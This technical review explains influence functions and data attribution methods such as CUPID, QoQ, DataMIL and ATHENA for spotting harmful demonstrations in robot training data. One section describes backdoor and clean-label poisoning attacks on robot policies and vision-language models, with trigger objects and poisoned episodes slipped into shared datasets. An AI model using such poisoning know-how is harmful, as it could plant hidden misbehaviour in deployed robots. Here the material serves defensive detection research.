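# Influence functions and data attribution for finding harmful robot demonstrations

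## Robot demonstrations and the ways they can be harmful

Imitation learning trains robots by example. A person performs a task through the robot many times, a computer records each run, and a model learns to reproduce what the person did. Nobody has to write rules for grasping a cup or folding a shirt, but the model copies mistakes as readily as skill, and a large training set can hold thousands of recordings that nobody has watched in full. To find the bad ones, researchers have turned to data attribution, the study of how a model's behaviour would change if its developers removed, added or reweighted particular training examples. One of its main tools is the influence function, which estimates that change from gradients without retraining the model.

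### From a recorded run to a trained policy

A robot arm on a table might be trained to pick up a cup and set it on a coaster. The training data often comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements. On cheap hardware, the person moves a small "leader" arm by hand, and a "follower" arm copies its joint positions. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that supports this arrangement on arms costing a few hundred euros. One recorded run of the task is called a demonstration, or episode. It pairs observations (camera images and joint positions) with the actions the operator took at those moments. A 15-second run at 30 frames per second gives 450 such pairs.

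The trained model is a policy, which maps what the robot observes to its next action or next short burst of actions. Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to get one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats it as ordinary supervised learning: collect demonstrations, choose a model, choose a loss, then adjust the model's parameters until the loss is small. For N demonstrations of H steps each, the loss is

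$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is one demonstration, $s$ an observation in it, $a$ the action the operator took, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. The term $\ell$ is the penalty for differing from the operator's action at that step, such as the squared or absolute difference between the predicted and recorded actions. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a paper on influence functions for robot data, uses the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the policy gives the operator's action a high probability. Every demonstration has the same weight in the sum, so a run in which the cup falls on the floor counts as much as one in which it lands on the coaster.

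A policy for a single task can be fairly small. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a larger policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the coaster". Among the models in LeRobot, the single-task policy ACT has 52 million parameters, the VLA SmolVLA has 450 million, and the VLA π0 has 3.5 billion.

To find out whether a policy works, somebody has to run it. One run is a rollout, scored as success or failure, and the share of successes is the success rate. This is slow on a real robot, because a person has to put the cup back each time, so sample sizes stay small. Ten rollouts leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, by the estimate of Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*

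### Why a low loss does not guarantee success

The loss is much easier to measure than success, but it is not a reliable substitute because it compares single steps on recordings, whereas each action in a rollout changes what the robot sees next. Suppose the gripper arrives one centimetre to the left of the cup, in a position no operator demonstrated. The camera view matches nothing in the training data, and the next action is likely to be a little worse. The textbook lists this problem, covariate shift, among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies.

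Cowling trained four families of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their performance in 930 real rollouts. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of those 110 rollouts, the arm never left its resting position. The operators had paused briefly before moving, and the policy had learned the pause. The held-out demonstrations could not expose this fault because the operator eventually moved in every one. After Cowling cut the idle lead-in from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70.

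Training loss was an even worse guide to performance on the robot. Models trained on only 12 demonstrations had the lowest loss and performed worst.

These results come from one task in one laboratory, under dimmer light than in the recordings, and part of the odd ranking between policies arises because Cowling scored them over different time spans. Among the SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm did start moving, lower held-out error still went with higher success (a rank correlation of −0.81). But the pauses ruined the policy even though they looked harmless on video and did not stand out in the loss, so checking the video and the loss can miss harmful data. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), an influence-function method for robots, starts from the same mismatch between loss and task success and instead scores each demonstration by its estimated effect on success.

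### Four kinds of harmful demonstration

Curation, the choice of which demonstrations to keep for training, has to deal with several quite different sorts of bad data.

**Noisy execution.** An operator with an unsteady hand may wobble the cup across the table and overshoot before correcting and completing the task. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) put faults of this sort into 40% of a simulated pick-and-place dataset, including jittery actions, tremor, detours and runs cut off halfway. The resulting policy succeeded in 55% of rollouts, against 72% for a policy trained on clean data. Bedi argues that the drop was not larger because wobbles go left about as often as right, so behaviour cloning averages much of the error away as demonstrations accumulate. This does not account for the runs cut off halfway. Bedi treats the sizes of these effects as suggestive because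 each condition had only three training runs. The harm is visible in ordinary operation because the robot is worse at its task.

In demonstrations of **a coherent wrong action or goal**, the operator moves smoothly but does the wrong thing, such as opening the gripper halfway to the coaster or placing the cup on the wrong shelf. More data of the same kind does not help, because the errors are consistent. When Bedi made 40% of the demonstrations release the object early, success fell from 63% with clean data to 36%. In a second simulation, from Bedi's *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), 64 of 80 demonstrations dropped the object, and the policy succeeded in 3% of rollouts, compared with 93% for one trained on only the 16 good demonstrations. Most real datasets contain a much smaller share of bad demonstrations. A careless operator or a saboteur could produce demonstrations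 like these, and a few test runs will show that something is wrong because the robot drops cups.

**A backdoor with altered actions.** A backdoor is a learned misbehaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. For example, a handful of demonstrations might have a certain sticker on the table and recorded actions that tip the cup over. A policy trained on the whole set may carry cups well until the sticker appears. In *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, a real arm told to put a carrot in a pot picks up a knife when the trigger, an eggplant, is in view. The harm does not show in ordinary operation. When Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, their robot still succeeded about half the time, as it had without them, but it never succeeded when the instruction contained the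 trigger word.

The term **clean-label backdoor** comes from image classification. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that a poisoned image can carry either a false label or the correct one. In a robot demonstration, the recorded action serves as the label. In a clean-label poisoned demonstration, the gripper therefore closes on the cup at the right time, but the camera image contains an added visual cue. Anyone who replayed the motion would see a good demonstration. The policy still learns to associate the cue with closing the gripper, and may later close it at the wrong moment because the cue is in view.

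The evidence for this last kind comes from a driving game, which differs considerably from controlling a robot arm. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, altered the images in about 2.3% of a simulated car-racing dataset and left every action unchanged. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned policy took the attacker's chosen action, accelerating, 96% of the time, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned policy. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy averaged 839 points a race and the unpoisoned one 841, so the harm again does not show in ordinary operation. Because the recorded actions were unchanged, checking them would not reveal the poisoning either.

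Noisy and coherent errors therefore lower the performance that developers already measure, and a search for the responsible demonstrations can begin from the failures. Backdoors leave measured performance roughly unchanged. Even a triggered failure might not arouse suspicion, because policies trained on clean data are brittle too. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that VLAs remain sensitive to lighting, object position and the wording of an instruction. If a robot fumbles a cup when an unfamiliar object is on the table, developers might blame a lack of training data rather than a backdoor.

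### Why shared data raises the question

A laboratory that records its own 200 demonstrations can watch all of them, but much robot data is no longer collected that way. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had openly shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format. Hugging Face's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026) reports that the company's public hub had 1,000 robotics datasets in early 2025 and 60,000 by the middle of 2026. Yang's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (December 2026), a news article on the company's autumn survey, reported that robotics had become the hub's second most popular dataset category, behind text generation.

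Pooling demonstrations brings in accidental errors, because operators differ in skill and automatic success checks sometimes pass failed runs. It also allows deliberate attacks. Bühler and Schutera point out that community platforms can't guarantee that contributors are honest, and that one malicious contributor can put poisoned episodes into a shared dataset. Watching every episode is unrealistic. Cadene and colleagues count about 137,000 shared episodes for just two models of low-cost arm. At 15 seconds each, that is roughly 570 hours of video, and a viewer who watched it all might well miss a clean-label poison.

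### What a flagging tool has to deliver

An automatic tool scores each demonstration and sorts the dataset from most to least suspect. Someone then has to choose a cut-off for flagging demonstrations, and most of the flagged ones should be harmful. Researchers measure the quality of the ranking separately from the share of flagged demonstrations that are harmful.

Suppose a tool ranks ten cup demonstrations, three of them bad, from most to least suspect as bad, good, bad, good, good, bad, good, good, good, good. The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random bad demonstration is ranked as more suspect than a random good one. Three bad and seven good demonstrations make 21 pairs of one bad and one good. The first bad demonstration ranks above all seven good ones, the second above six, and the third above four,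 so 17 of the 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.81. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average. An AUROC below 0.5 means the tool tends to rank good demonstrations as more suspect than bad ones.

Precision and recall depend on the cut-off, which is the number of demonstrations the developer removes. Precision is the share of flagged demonstrations that are bad, and recall is the share of bad demonstrations that the tool flags. If the developer removes the three most suspect demonstrations, two are bad and one is good, so precision and recall are both 2/3. Removing six instead catches all three bad ones, which raises recall to 1, but it also discards three of the seven good ones, which lowers precision to 1/2. The AUROC is 0.81 in both cases because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

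The gap between AUROC and precision is much wider when poisoned episodes are rare. In a dataset like Bühler and Schutera's, with 3 poisoned episodes and 320 clean ones, a score that ranked all three poisoned episodes directly behind the 16 most suspicious-looking clean ones would have a high AUROC of 0.95. But a reviewer would have to flag 19 episodes to catch all three, and precision would be only 16%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, accordingly reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which researchers favour when bad cases are rare.

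The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged episodes. If a person reviews each one, 16 false alarms waste a few minutes, but a program that deletes them removes data the policy may need, such as the only runs in which the cup stood near the edge of the table. The loss can be serious in small datasets. In Cowling's experiments, ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100.

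A good ranking can also fail to help if the cut-off is wrong. In Bedi's second simulation, the score with the highest AUROC, 0.80, led to a policy that succeeded in 13% of rollouts, while a score with an AUROC of 0.64 led to one that succeeded in 90%. Bedi concludes that curation methods should be judged by how well the trained policy performs, which seems right. The numbers are harder to interpret, because the experiment kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations when only 16 were good, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 bad ones in the training set.

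Researchers have mostly designed scores for robot data to detect clumsiness and failure. Agia and colleagues aim to raise a policy's success rate, and in their formal set-up they assume that every demonstration completes the task but that some still do more harm than good. Bedi audits scores for smoothness, typicality and similar qualities on simulated operator errors. It is an open question whether any such score can also find a deliberately poisoned demonstration when the robot still performs normally. At the end of their paper, Bühler and Schutera leave open how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect and how that number changes as datasets grow.

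## Scoring a demonstration by its effect on task success

The most direct way to test whether a demonstration harms a policy is to remove the demonstration, retrain the policy and compare success rates. For a dataset of 320 demonstrations, that means 320 training runs, each followed by enough rollouts to detect a usually tiny difference. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on one trained policy.

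### The influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Hampel described them in 1974. Koh and Liang brought them into modern machine learning in 2017 with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and the robot methods build on their derivation.

Take a model whose parameters $\theta$ minimise the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ over $n$ training examples. Instead of removing an example $z$, give it a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new parameters $\theta(\epsilon)$ minimise $\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$, so the gradient of that sum is zero there:

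$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$C\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z;\theta)=0$$

where $C$ (for curvature) is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Solving for $d\theta/d\epsilon$ shows how the parameters move. If $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the error on a test case, the chain rule then gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

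$$\Psi(z)=\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss, $\nabla\ell$, points in the direction that would make the model fit $z$ worse, and the minus sign reverses it. The inverse Hessian determines how far the parameters move. If the rest of the dataset tightly constrains a parameter, the loss curves steeply and extra weight on one example barely moves it, whereas the same weight moves a parameter a long way if the loss is nearly flat. Finally, $\nabla f$ converts the parameter change into a change in the quantity of interest.

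Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing an example $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, which changes $f$ by about $-\Psi(z)/n$.

As a toy example, suppose a policy's only parameter is the height at which the robot releases the cup. Four operators released it 1 cm above the coaster and a fifth released it at 6 cm. With half the squared error as the loss, the trained policy uses the mean, 2 cm, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the fifth demonstration is 2 − 6 = −4, so extra weight on it would raise the release height at a rate of 4 cm per unit of weight. Each demonstration has a weight of 1/5, so removing the fifth should lower the height by 0.8 cm. If each extra centimetre lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, the predicted gain is eight points.

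Retraining on the other four demonstrations gives a height of 1 cm, so the true drop is 1 cm and the true gain is ten points. The estimate is too small because it extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change in the demonstration's weight to its complete removal. In large datasets the gap is usually negligible, but it remains large for an unusual example that strongly affects the model on its own.

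### CUPID: from single actions to task success

CUPID uses this formula with task success as the quantity of interest. Agia and colleagues give each rollout a return of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The expected return $J$ is then twice the success rate minus one, so a policy that succeeds three times out of four has an expected return of 0.5. The example being reweighted is a whole demonstration $\xi$, whose loss $\ell_\xi$ is the average over its $H$ steps. Its performance influence is

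$$\Psi_{\text{perf}}(\xi)=\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla J(\pi_\theta)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_\xi(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is hard to compute. Whether the cup lands on the coaster depends on friction, the cup's weight and the slack in the robot's joints, and nobody has equations for all of these to differentiate.

Agia and colleagues get around this with the log-derivative trick, an identity that reinforcement learning has long relied on. The expected return is a sum over all possible rollouts $\tau$ of the probability $p(\tau)$ times the return $R(\tau)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. And $p(\tau)$ is a product of three sorts of terms: the chance of the starting scene, the policy's probability for each action, and the chance of each next observation given that action. Taking the logarithm turns the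 product into a sum. Only the policy's own terms contain $\theta$, so the physics drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big]$$

Running the policy and recording whether it succeeded is enough to estimate the right-hand side.

Put this back into the performance influence and it breaks up into small pieces, one for every pairing of a rollout step $(s',a')$ with a demonstration step $(s,a)$. Agia and colleagues call each piece an action influence:

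$$\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

It estimates how much more likely the rollout action would become if the demonstration step had more weight in training. Their Proposition 1 states that performance influence is the sum of these pieces, weighted by the return and averaged over rollouts:

$$\Psi_{\text{perf}}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

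Suppose the robot tips the cup in a failed rollout, and one demonstration contains a similar wrist motion. Giving that demonstration more weight would make the tipping more likely, so its action influence is positive. Multiplying this influence by the failed rollout's return of −1 lowers the demonstration's score. In a successful rollout, the same similarity would raise the score.

The proposition assumes that training has reached the parameters with the lowest loss, that the loss has second derivatives, and that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction. It also assumes that all runs have the same length, but only to keep the notation short. If the lengths differ, the same proof works with sums instead of per-demonstration averages, and the $1/H$ disappears.

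A developer trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it $m$ times and labels each rollout as a success or a failure. For each pair of rollout and demonstration, a program adds up the action influences and multiplies the total by +1 if the rollout succeeded or −1 if it failed. It averages these values over the rollouts to score each demonstration, then discards the $k$ demonstrations with the lowest scores. The method does not determine $k$. The same calculation can rank new demonstrations that are not yet in the training set, and the developer then adds those with the highest scores.

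Agia and colleagues used 100 rollouts for each simulated task and 25 for each task on a real arm. If each rollout and demonstration had 450 steps, 25 rollouts and 120 demonstrations would give about 600 million pairs of steps. Failed rollouts matter as much as successful ones. The method also worked with a return of 0 for failures, but failed rollouts then contribute nothing, and Agia and colleagues warn that this version may need more rollouts.

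Agia and colleagues used diffusion policies for their main experiments. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in repeated passes until an action is left, so there is no simple expression for $\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')$. The natural substitute is the training loss, which measures how well the network predicts the noise, but Agia and colleagues found that it worked poorly. The demonstration steps with the highest influence rarely resembled the rollout steps in question. Following earlier work on image generators, they replaced both the log-probability and the loss with the average squared size of the network's noise prediction, which makes no reference to a correct action. The evidence for this choice is mainly empirical, since on image generators it predicted the effect of removing an example better than the loss did.

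They also offer an optional quality term that ignores success and failure:

$$\Psi_{\text{qual}}(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\Big[\max_{(s',a')\in\tau}\,\min_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi-\min_{(s',a')\in\tau}\,\max_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\Big]$$

The first part is low when a demonstration contains steps with strongly negative influence throughout the rollout. The second part, which the formula subtracts, is high when the demonstration contains steps with strongly positive influence throughout. A demonstration with extreme influences in either direction therefore gets a low score, on the theory that they indicate erratic data. The combined version, CUPID-Quality, rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally. The extra term makes the ranking more stable when there are few rollouts, but it is a guess about what good data looks like. It helped on tasks that need precise motion and hurt on others.

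### QoQ: comparing gradients with trusted demonstrations

Collecting and labelling rollouts on a real robot takes time. The method in *Quality over Quantity* (QoQ) uses a trusted set, a small collection of demonstrations known to be good, instead of scored failures. Most of the paper's experiments used ten successful runs as the trusted set.

QoQ also leaves out the inverse Hessian, a shortcut it takes from TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. The reasoning behind TracIn is simple. When training takes a small step to reduce the loss on example A, the loss on example B falls too if the two gradients point the same way, and rises if they point in opposite directions. The dot product of the gradients therefore approximates the effect of A on B at that moment, and TracIn adds up such products over the course of training. QoQ uses only the finished policy and rescales each gradient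 to length one:

$$g(s,a)=\frac{\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert}$$

The score of a training step is its best match among all steps in the trusted set $V$:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in V}\,g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a)$$

Every gradient has length one, so the score lies between −1 and 1. The score differs from the usual formula mainly in taking the maximum over the trusted set instead of a sum or average. A good run of the cup task includes reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. A training step in which the gripper closes on the cup should resemble the trusted grasping steps, and its poor match with the carrying steps is only noise. The drawback is that a step gets full credit for one close match and no penalty if its gradient opposes all the others in the trusted set.

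QoQ then averages the step scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages. Choosing individual steps instead gave worse policies, because the selection included many near-identical grasping moments and left out much of the reaching.

What the trusted set contains also matters. In the simulated task of placing a drink can in the right bin, the robot reached for the can in the same way in successful and failed demonstrations. The trusted runs therefore excluded the reaching part, so that the score would depend on what happened afterwards.

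When no trusted set exists, QoQ can use rollouts of the trained policy. It scores the training data once against the successful rollouts and once against the failed ones, then subtracts the failure score from the success score, weighting each by its number of rollouts. One experiment, on a cabinet-opening task, used 5 successes and 15 failures. Used this way, QoQ is similar to CUPID, except that it takes a maximum instead of a sum and does not correct for curvature.

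### DataMIL: learning the effect of data from training runs

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, had a slightly different problem in mind. A laboratory has a handful of demonstrations of a new task and wants to know which parts of a huge collection from other tasks would help. Their answer is a datamodel, a function that predicts how well a policy would perform if somebody trained it on a given subset of the data. They use the simplest kind, in which every item $z_i$ has a fixed score $\tau(z_i)$ and the prediction for a subset $D'$ is the sum:

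$$\hat f(D')=\sum_{z_i\in D'}\tau(z_i)$$

Choosing data is then just a matter of taking the items with the highest scores. Dass and colleagues estimate the scores in two ways.

The regression method trains many policies on random subsets of the demonstrations, measures how often each one succeeds, and uses linear regression to estimate a score for each demonstration. If policies trained with a certain demonstration succeed 60% of the time on average and those trained without it 64%, its score will be about −4 points. The method needs no calculus and no assumptions about the shape of the loss, but it requires training so many policies that it is infeasible for large ones. In the MetaWorld simulator, Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks, each on a random tenth of the data, which took eight hours on eight A100 GPUs. They used the same networks for all 50 tasks, so the compute per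 task was modest.

The metagradient method trains the policy with an adjustable weight on every item, then differentiates the final performance with respect to those weights by working backwards through the training steps. This also gives an influence function, but one computed from the actual training steps, without an inverse Hessian. Differentiating through all of training would have taken too much computation, so Dass and colleagues covered only the last 100 of 1,100 to 5,100 steps and averaged the results over 20 to 30 rounds.

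Differentiation requires a smooth measure of performance, and a count of successes is not smooth. DataMIL therefore uses the policy's loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the new task. This looks risky after Cowling's ball-and-basket experiments, in which the policy with the lowest held-out error almost never succeeded. Dass and colleagues checked it on four simulated tasks by running the regression method once with real success rates and once with held-out loss. Policies trained on the data chosen by loss did only slightly worse. The two findings are compatible because Cowling compared finished policies of different kinds, whereas DataMIL uses the loss to rank data for a single kind of policy, which is less demanding. But DataMIL would miss a fault that the held-out demonstrations share with the training data, like the pause in Cowling's recordings, for the same reason that the held-out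 error missed it.

Scores for single steps are very noisy because each step appears only a few times in training. DataMIL pools them over segments of 15 steps or, in the largest collections, over whole demonstrations. On a smaller benchmark, segments gave better policies than whole demonstrations, whereas QoQ found that whole demonstrations worked better than single steps. Fifteen steps may be enough to average out the noise.

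The three methods also differ in their attribution query, which is the behaviour they try to trace back to the training data. CUPID uses the policy's own rollouts, QoQ uses trusted demonstrations, and DataMIL uses demonstrations of the target task. Each method can find only the data that affects the behaviour in its query.

### Making the calculation affordable

The size of the Hessian is the obstacle for methods that keep it, because the formula needs its inverse. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policies in the CUPID experiments have 24 million parameters. The full Hessian of such a policy would have 24 million rows and columns, or about 576 trillion entries.

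CUPID avoids this with TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a general attribution method developed for image and language models. TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. It then represents each training example by its gradient, which turns the problem into a regression with those gradients as inputs. Statisticians have long had a good formula for estimating how leaving out one example changes such a model.

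TRAK then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it from millions of numbers to a few thousand. This keeps much of the relevant information because the influence formula is built from dot products, which random projections roughly preserve. CUPID projects each gradient down to 4,000 numbers.

Finally, TRAK replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which uses products of first derivatives and needs no second derivatives. In the notation of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a paper on whether training data affects small and large models alike, the scores of all training examples for a test case $z$ are

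$$\tau_{\text{TRAK}}(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the projected gradient of the test case, and $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of the training examples. $Q$ holds one factor per training example, which is larger when the model fits that example worse. The matrix to invert, $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$, now has 4,000 rows and columns, or 16 million entries.

The exact regression formula also has a denominator that corrects for how strongly each example influences the model. In the toy policy above, dividing the estimated 0.8 cm by 1 − 1/5 gives the true 1 cm. Park and colleagues left the denominator out because it made little difference to their predictions. On two standard benchmarks, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels fitted by regression, but 100 to 1,000 times faster.

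QoQ also reduces computation by compressing the gradients with a less demanding random scheme and computing them for only some layers of the network. On a banana-grasping task, between 82% and 84% of the data it kept came from successful runs, whether it used gradients from the action layers, the vision and language layers or all of them.

Agia and colleagues estimate that, even with TRAK, scoring a dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy. Computing DataMIL's metagradients is three to five times slower than ordinary training. For a collection of 300,000 demonstrations, it took three to four days on four A100 GPUs.

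Data attribution is harder still for billion-parameter VLAs. Xu and colleagues tried the TRAK-style calculation on π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters by their count, with demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks. The full gradients were so large that a GPU with 140 gigabytes of memory could handle only one example at a time. The calculation took about 8,055 GPU-hours, or eleven months on a single GPU.

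Most of ATHENA's savings in computation come from the structure of gradients in linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of such a network. For one example, a linear layer's gradient is the product of two short vectors: the layer's input and the error signal that comes back from the output. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, its gradient has a million entries, and projecting it to 4,096 numbers takes about four billion multiplications. ATHENA projects the two vectors separately, say to 64 numbers each, and multiplies the results to get 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. This takes about 130,000 multiplications and avoids storing the full gradient in memory. The technique comes from LoGRA, an attribution method for language models. In the 50-task test, it cut the time for the gradients from 8,004.6 GPU-hours to 23.2.

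Inverting the projected matrix takes the smaller share of the compute. Instead of inverting the full matrix, ATHENA finds the $r$ directions in which the projected gradients are largest overall and works only within those, which cut this step from 50 GPU-hours to 2.5. The total came to 25.7 GPU-hours, about 313 times less than Xu and colleagues' own unaccelerated version, though part of the gain arises because ATHENA can process examples in batches. These figures exclude the rollouts, which Xu and colleagues name as a remaining obstacle on real robots.

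The low-rank step also loses information, because it keeps the directions that many demonstrations share and discards others, including those that only a few unusual demonstrations use. The inverse Hessian would have given these rarely used directions the most weight.

ATHENA also has to handle many tasks at once, and a single ranking by raw influence favours tasks with large gradients. When Xu and colleagues used such a ranking to keep two thirds of a real-robot dataset, they kept 115 of 120 fruit-picking demonstrations but only 13 of 120 bowl-stacking ones. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration twice, once by its influence on rollouts of its own task and once by its influence on rollouts of all the other tasks. It converts both ranks to scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so a demonstration must score reasonably well on both to be kept.

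### Where the approximations break

The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with the trained model at the bottom, which neural networks don't have. Training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, and the loss surface has flat stretches and directions that curve downwards, so the inverse Hessian may not exist. The Gauss–Newton approximation and a small constant added to the matrix (ATHENA uses one) make the calculation possible, although the assumption is still false.

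Park and colleagues tested attribution methods with the linear datamodelling score. They trained models on random subsets of the data and checked how well the summed scores of each subset's examples predicted the order of the models' outputs. Older influence-function estimates did poorly on this test for image and text networks. TRAK did much better, partly because it can average over several independently trained models. CUPID uses only one policy to save time, but Agia and colleagues expect that using more would improve its accuracy.

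In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyze theoretically the error that each of TRAK's approximations introduces. The leave-one-out formula adds little error. The linear approximation and the projection can both cause large errors, especially when the projection dimension is small compared with the number of parameters, and these errors can considerably change the exact ranking of the training examples. TRAK still separates examples with very large influence from those with very little.

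For curation, this means the top and bottom of the list are more reliable than the middle, where the cut-off often falls. Even this may not hold for robots, because Tong and colleagues proved their main results for models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas π0 had almost 6,000 parameters for every recorded time step in the ATHENA test.

Another difficulty is that all these methods score a group of demonstrations by adding up its members' scores, which ignores interactions between them. Suppose two nearly identical demonstrations both release the cup too early. Removing either one may change little, because the other still teaches the mistake, so both can get mild scores even though removing the pair would help a lot. Ignoring interactions can also lead to the loss of useful data. If the only two runs with the cup near the table's edge each look dispensable on their own,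 a program that deletes both leaves the policy with no example of that situation. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection ignores such interactions and expect this to limit the gains when the selected set is large. DataMIL's regression method uses results from whole subsets, but the linear model it fits to them cannot represent interactions either.

Having few rollouts also makes the influence estimates noisy. CUPID gives every step of a rollout the same return, so if the robot reaches for a cup perfectly and then drops it, the reach counts as part of a failure. Only averaging over many rollouts can correct this. In tests by Agia and colleagues, the quality of the selected data settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two simpler simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 on a harder task with two arms. They rightly point out that ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones requires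 less precision than estimating each influence exactly, but their real-robot experiments used 25 rollouts, the bottom of the range for the simpler tasks.

In one of those experiments, all the rollouts of the original policy failed, yet CUPID still identified the demonstrations behind the failing strategy. In theory, if a policy always fails, small changes to its parameters leave its success rate at zero, and with enough rollouts the log-derivative formula would give every demonstration a score of zero. The substitute for the log-probability probably explains the result. It does not cancel out in the same way, so the score largely measures how closely a demonstration resembles the failed rollouts. This was useful here, but it is not the derivative of task success that Proposition 1 describes.

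## How well influence scores remove low-quality demonstrations

A curation score works if removing the lowest-ranked demonstrations improves the policy. To test this, researchers remove them, retrain the policy on the rest and count its successes. Some also report what share of the remaining data is good. This is quicker to measure, but Bedi's simulations showed that it can be a poor predictor of the policy's performance.

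### Failed runs and clumsy operators

Outright failures should be the easiest low-quality demonstrations to find. *Quality over Quantity* (QoQ) tests its method on the simulated drink-can task from the RoboMimic benchmark, using a dataset of 100 successful and 100 failed runs. With ten successful runs as the trusted set, QoQ kept 100 demonstrations. Successful runs supplied 99.4% of the recorded steps in this selection, compared with 55.4% in the full dataset. The policy trained on the selection succeeded in 99.2% of rollouts.

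QoQ's developers compared it with two methods that look for data similar to the trusted runs. Behavior Retrieval compares observations and actions, and Flow Retrieval compares movement in the camera images. Flow Retrieval was the better of the two in this test and led to a success rate of 76.0%.

Real data was harder to sort. A Franka arm, a common research robot, had to grasp a banana, and in 40 of the 100 demonstrations it missed the banana or gripped it badly. About a sixth of the data QoQ kept came from those 40 demonstrations. Even so, the retrained policy, a VLA called GR00T N1, succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method. Both figures are averages over three training runs, and results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 9 and 18 points respectively.

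In both tests, QoQ's developers gave it an advantage by keeping exactly as many demonstrations as there were successes. A laboratory that knows the number of successes usually also knows which runs failed, and can delete them without a score. The tests still show that gradients can recover a missing success label from ten good examples. When the number of successes is unknown, QoQ's developers keep half the data by default and recommend trying several sizes.

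Demonstrations that succeed clumsily are a subtler problem. Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three RoboMimic tasks, each with 300 quality-labeled demonstrations by several people. In Lift, the robot picks up a cube; in Square, it fits a square nut over a peg; and in Transport, two arms work together to move an object. Agia and colleagues measured each retrained policy over 500 rollouts and averaged the results over three random seeds. They tested removal starting from a random two thirds of the demonstrations, and tested the selection of new data by adding to a starting set of one third.

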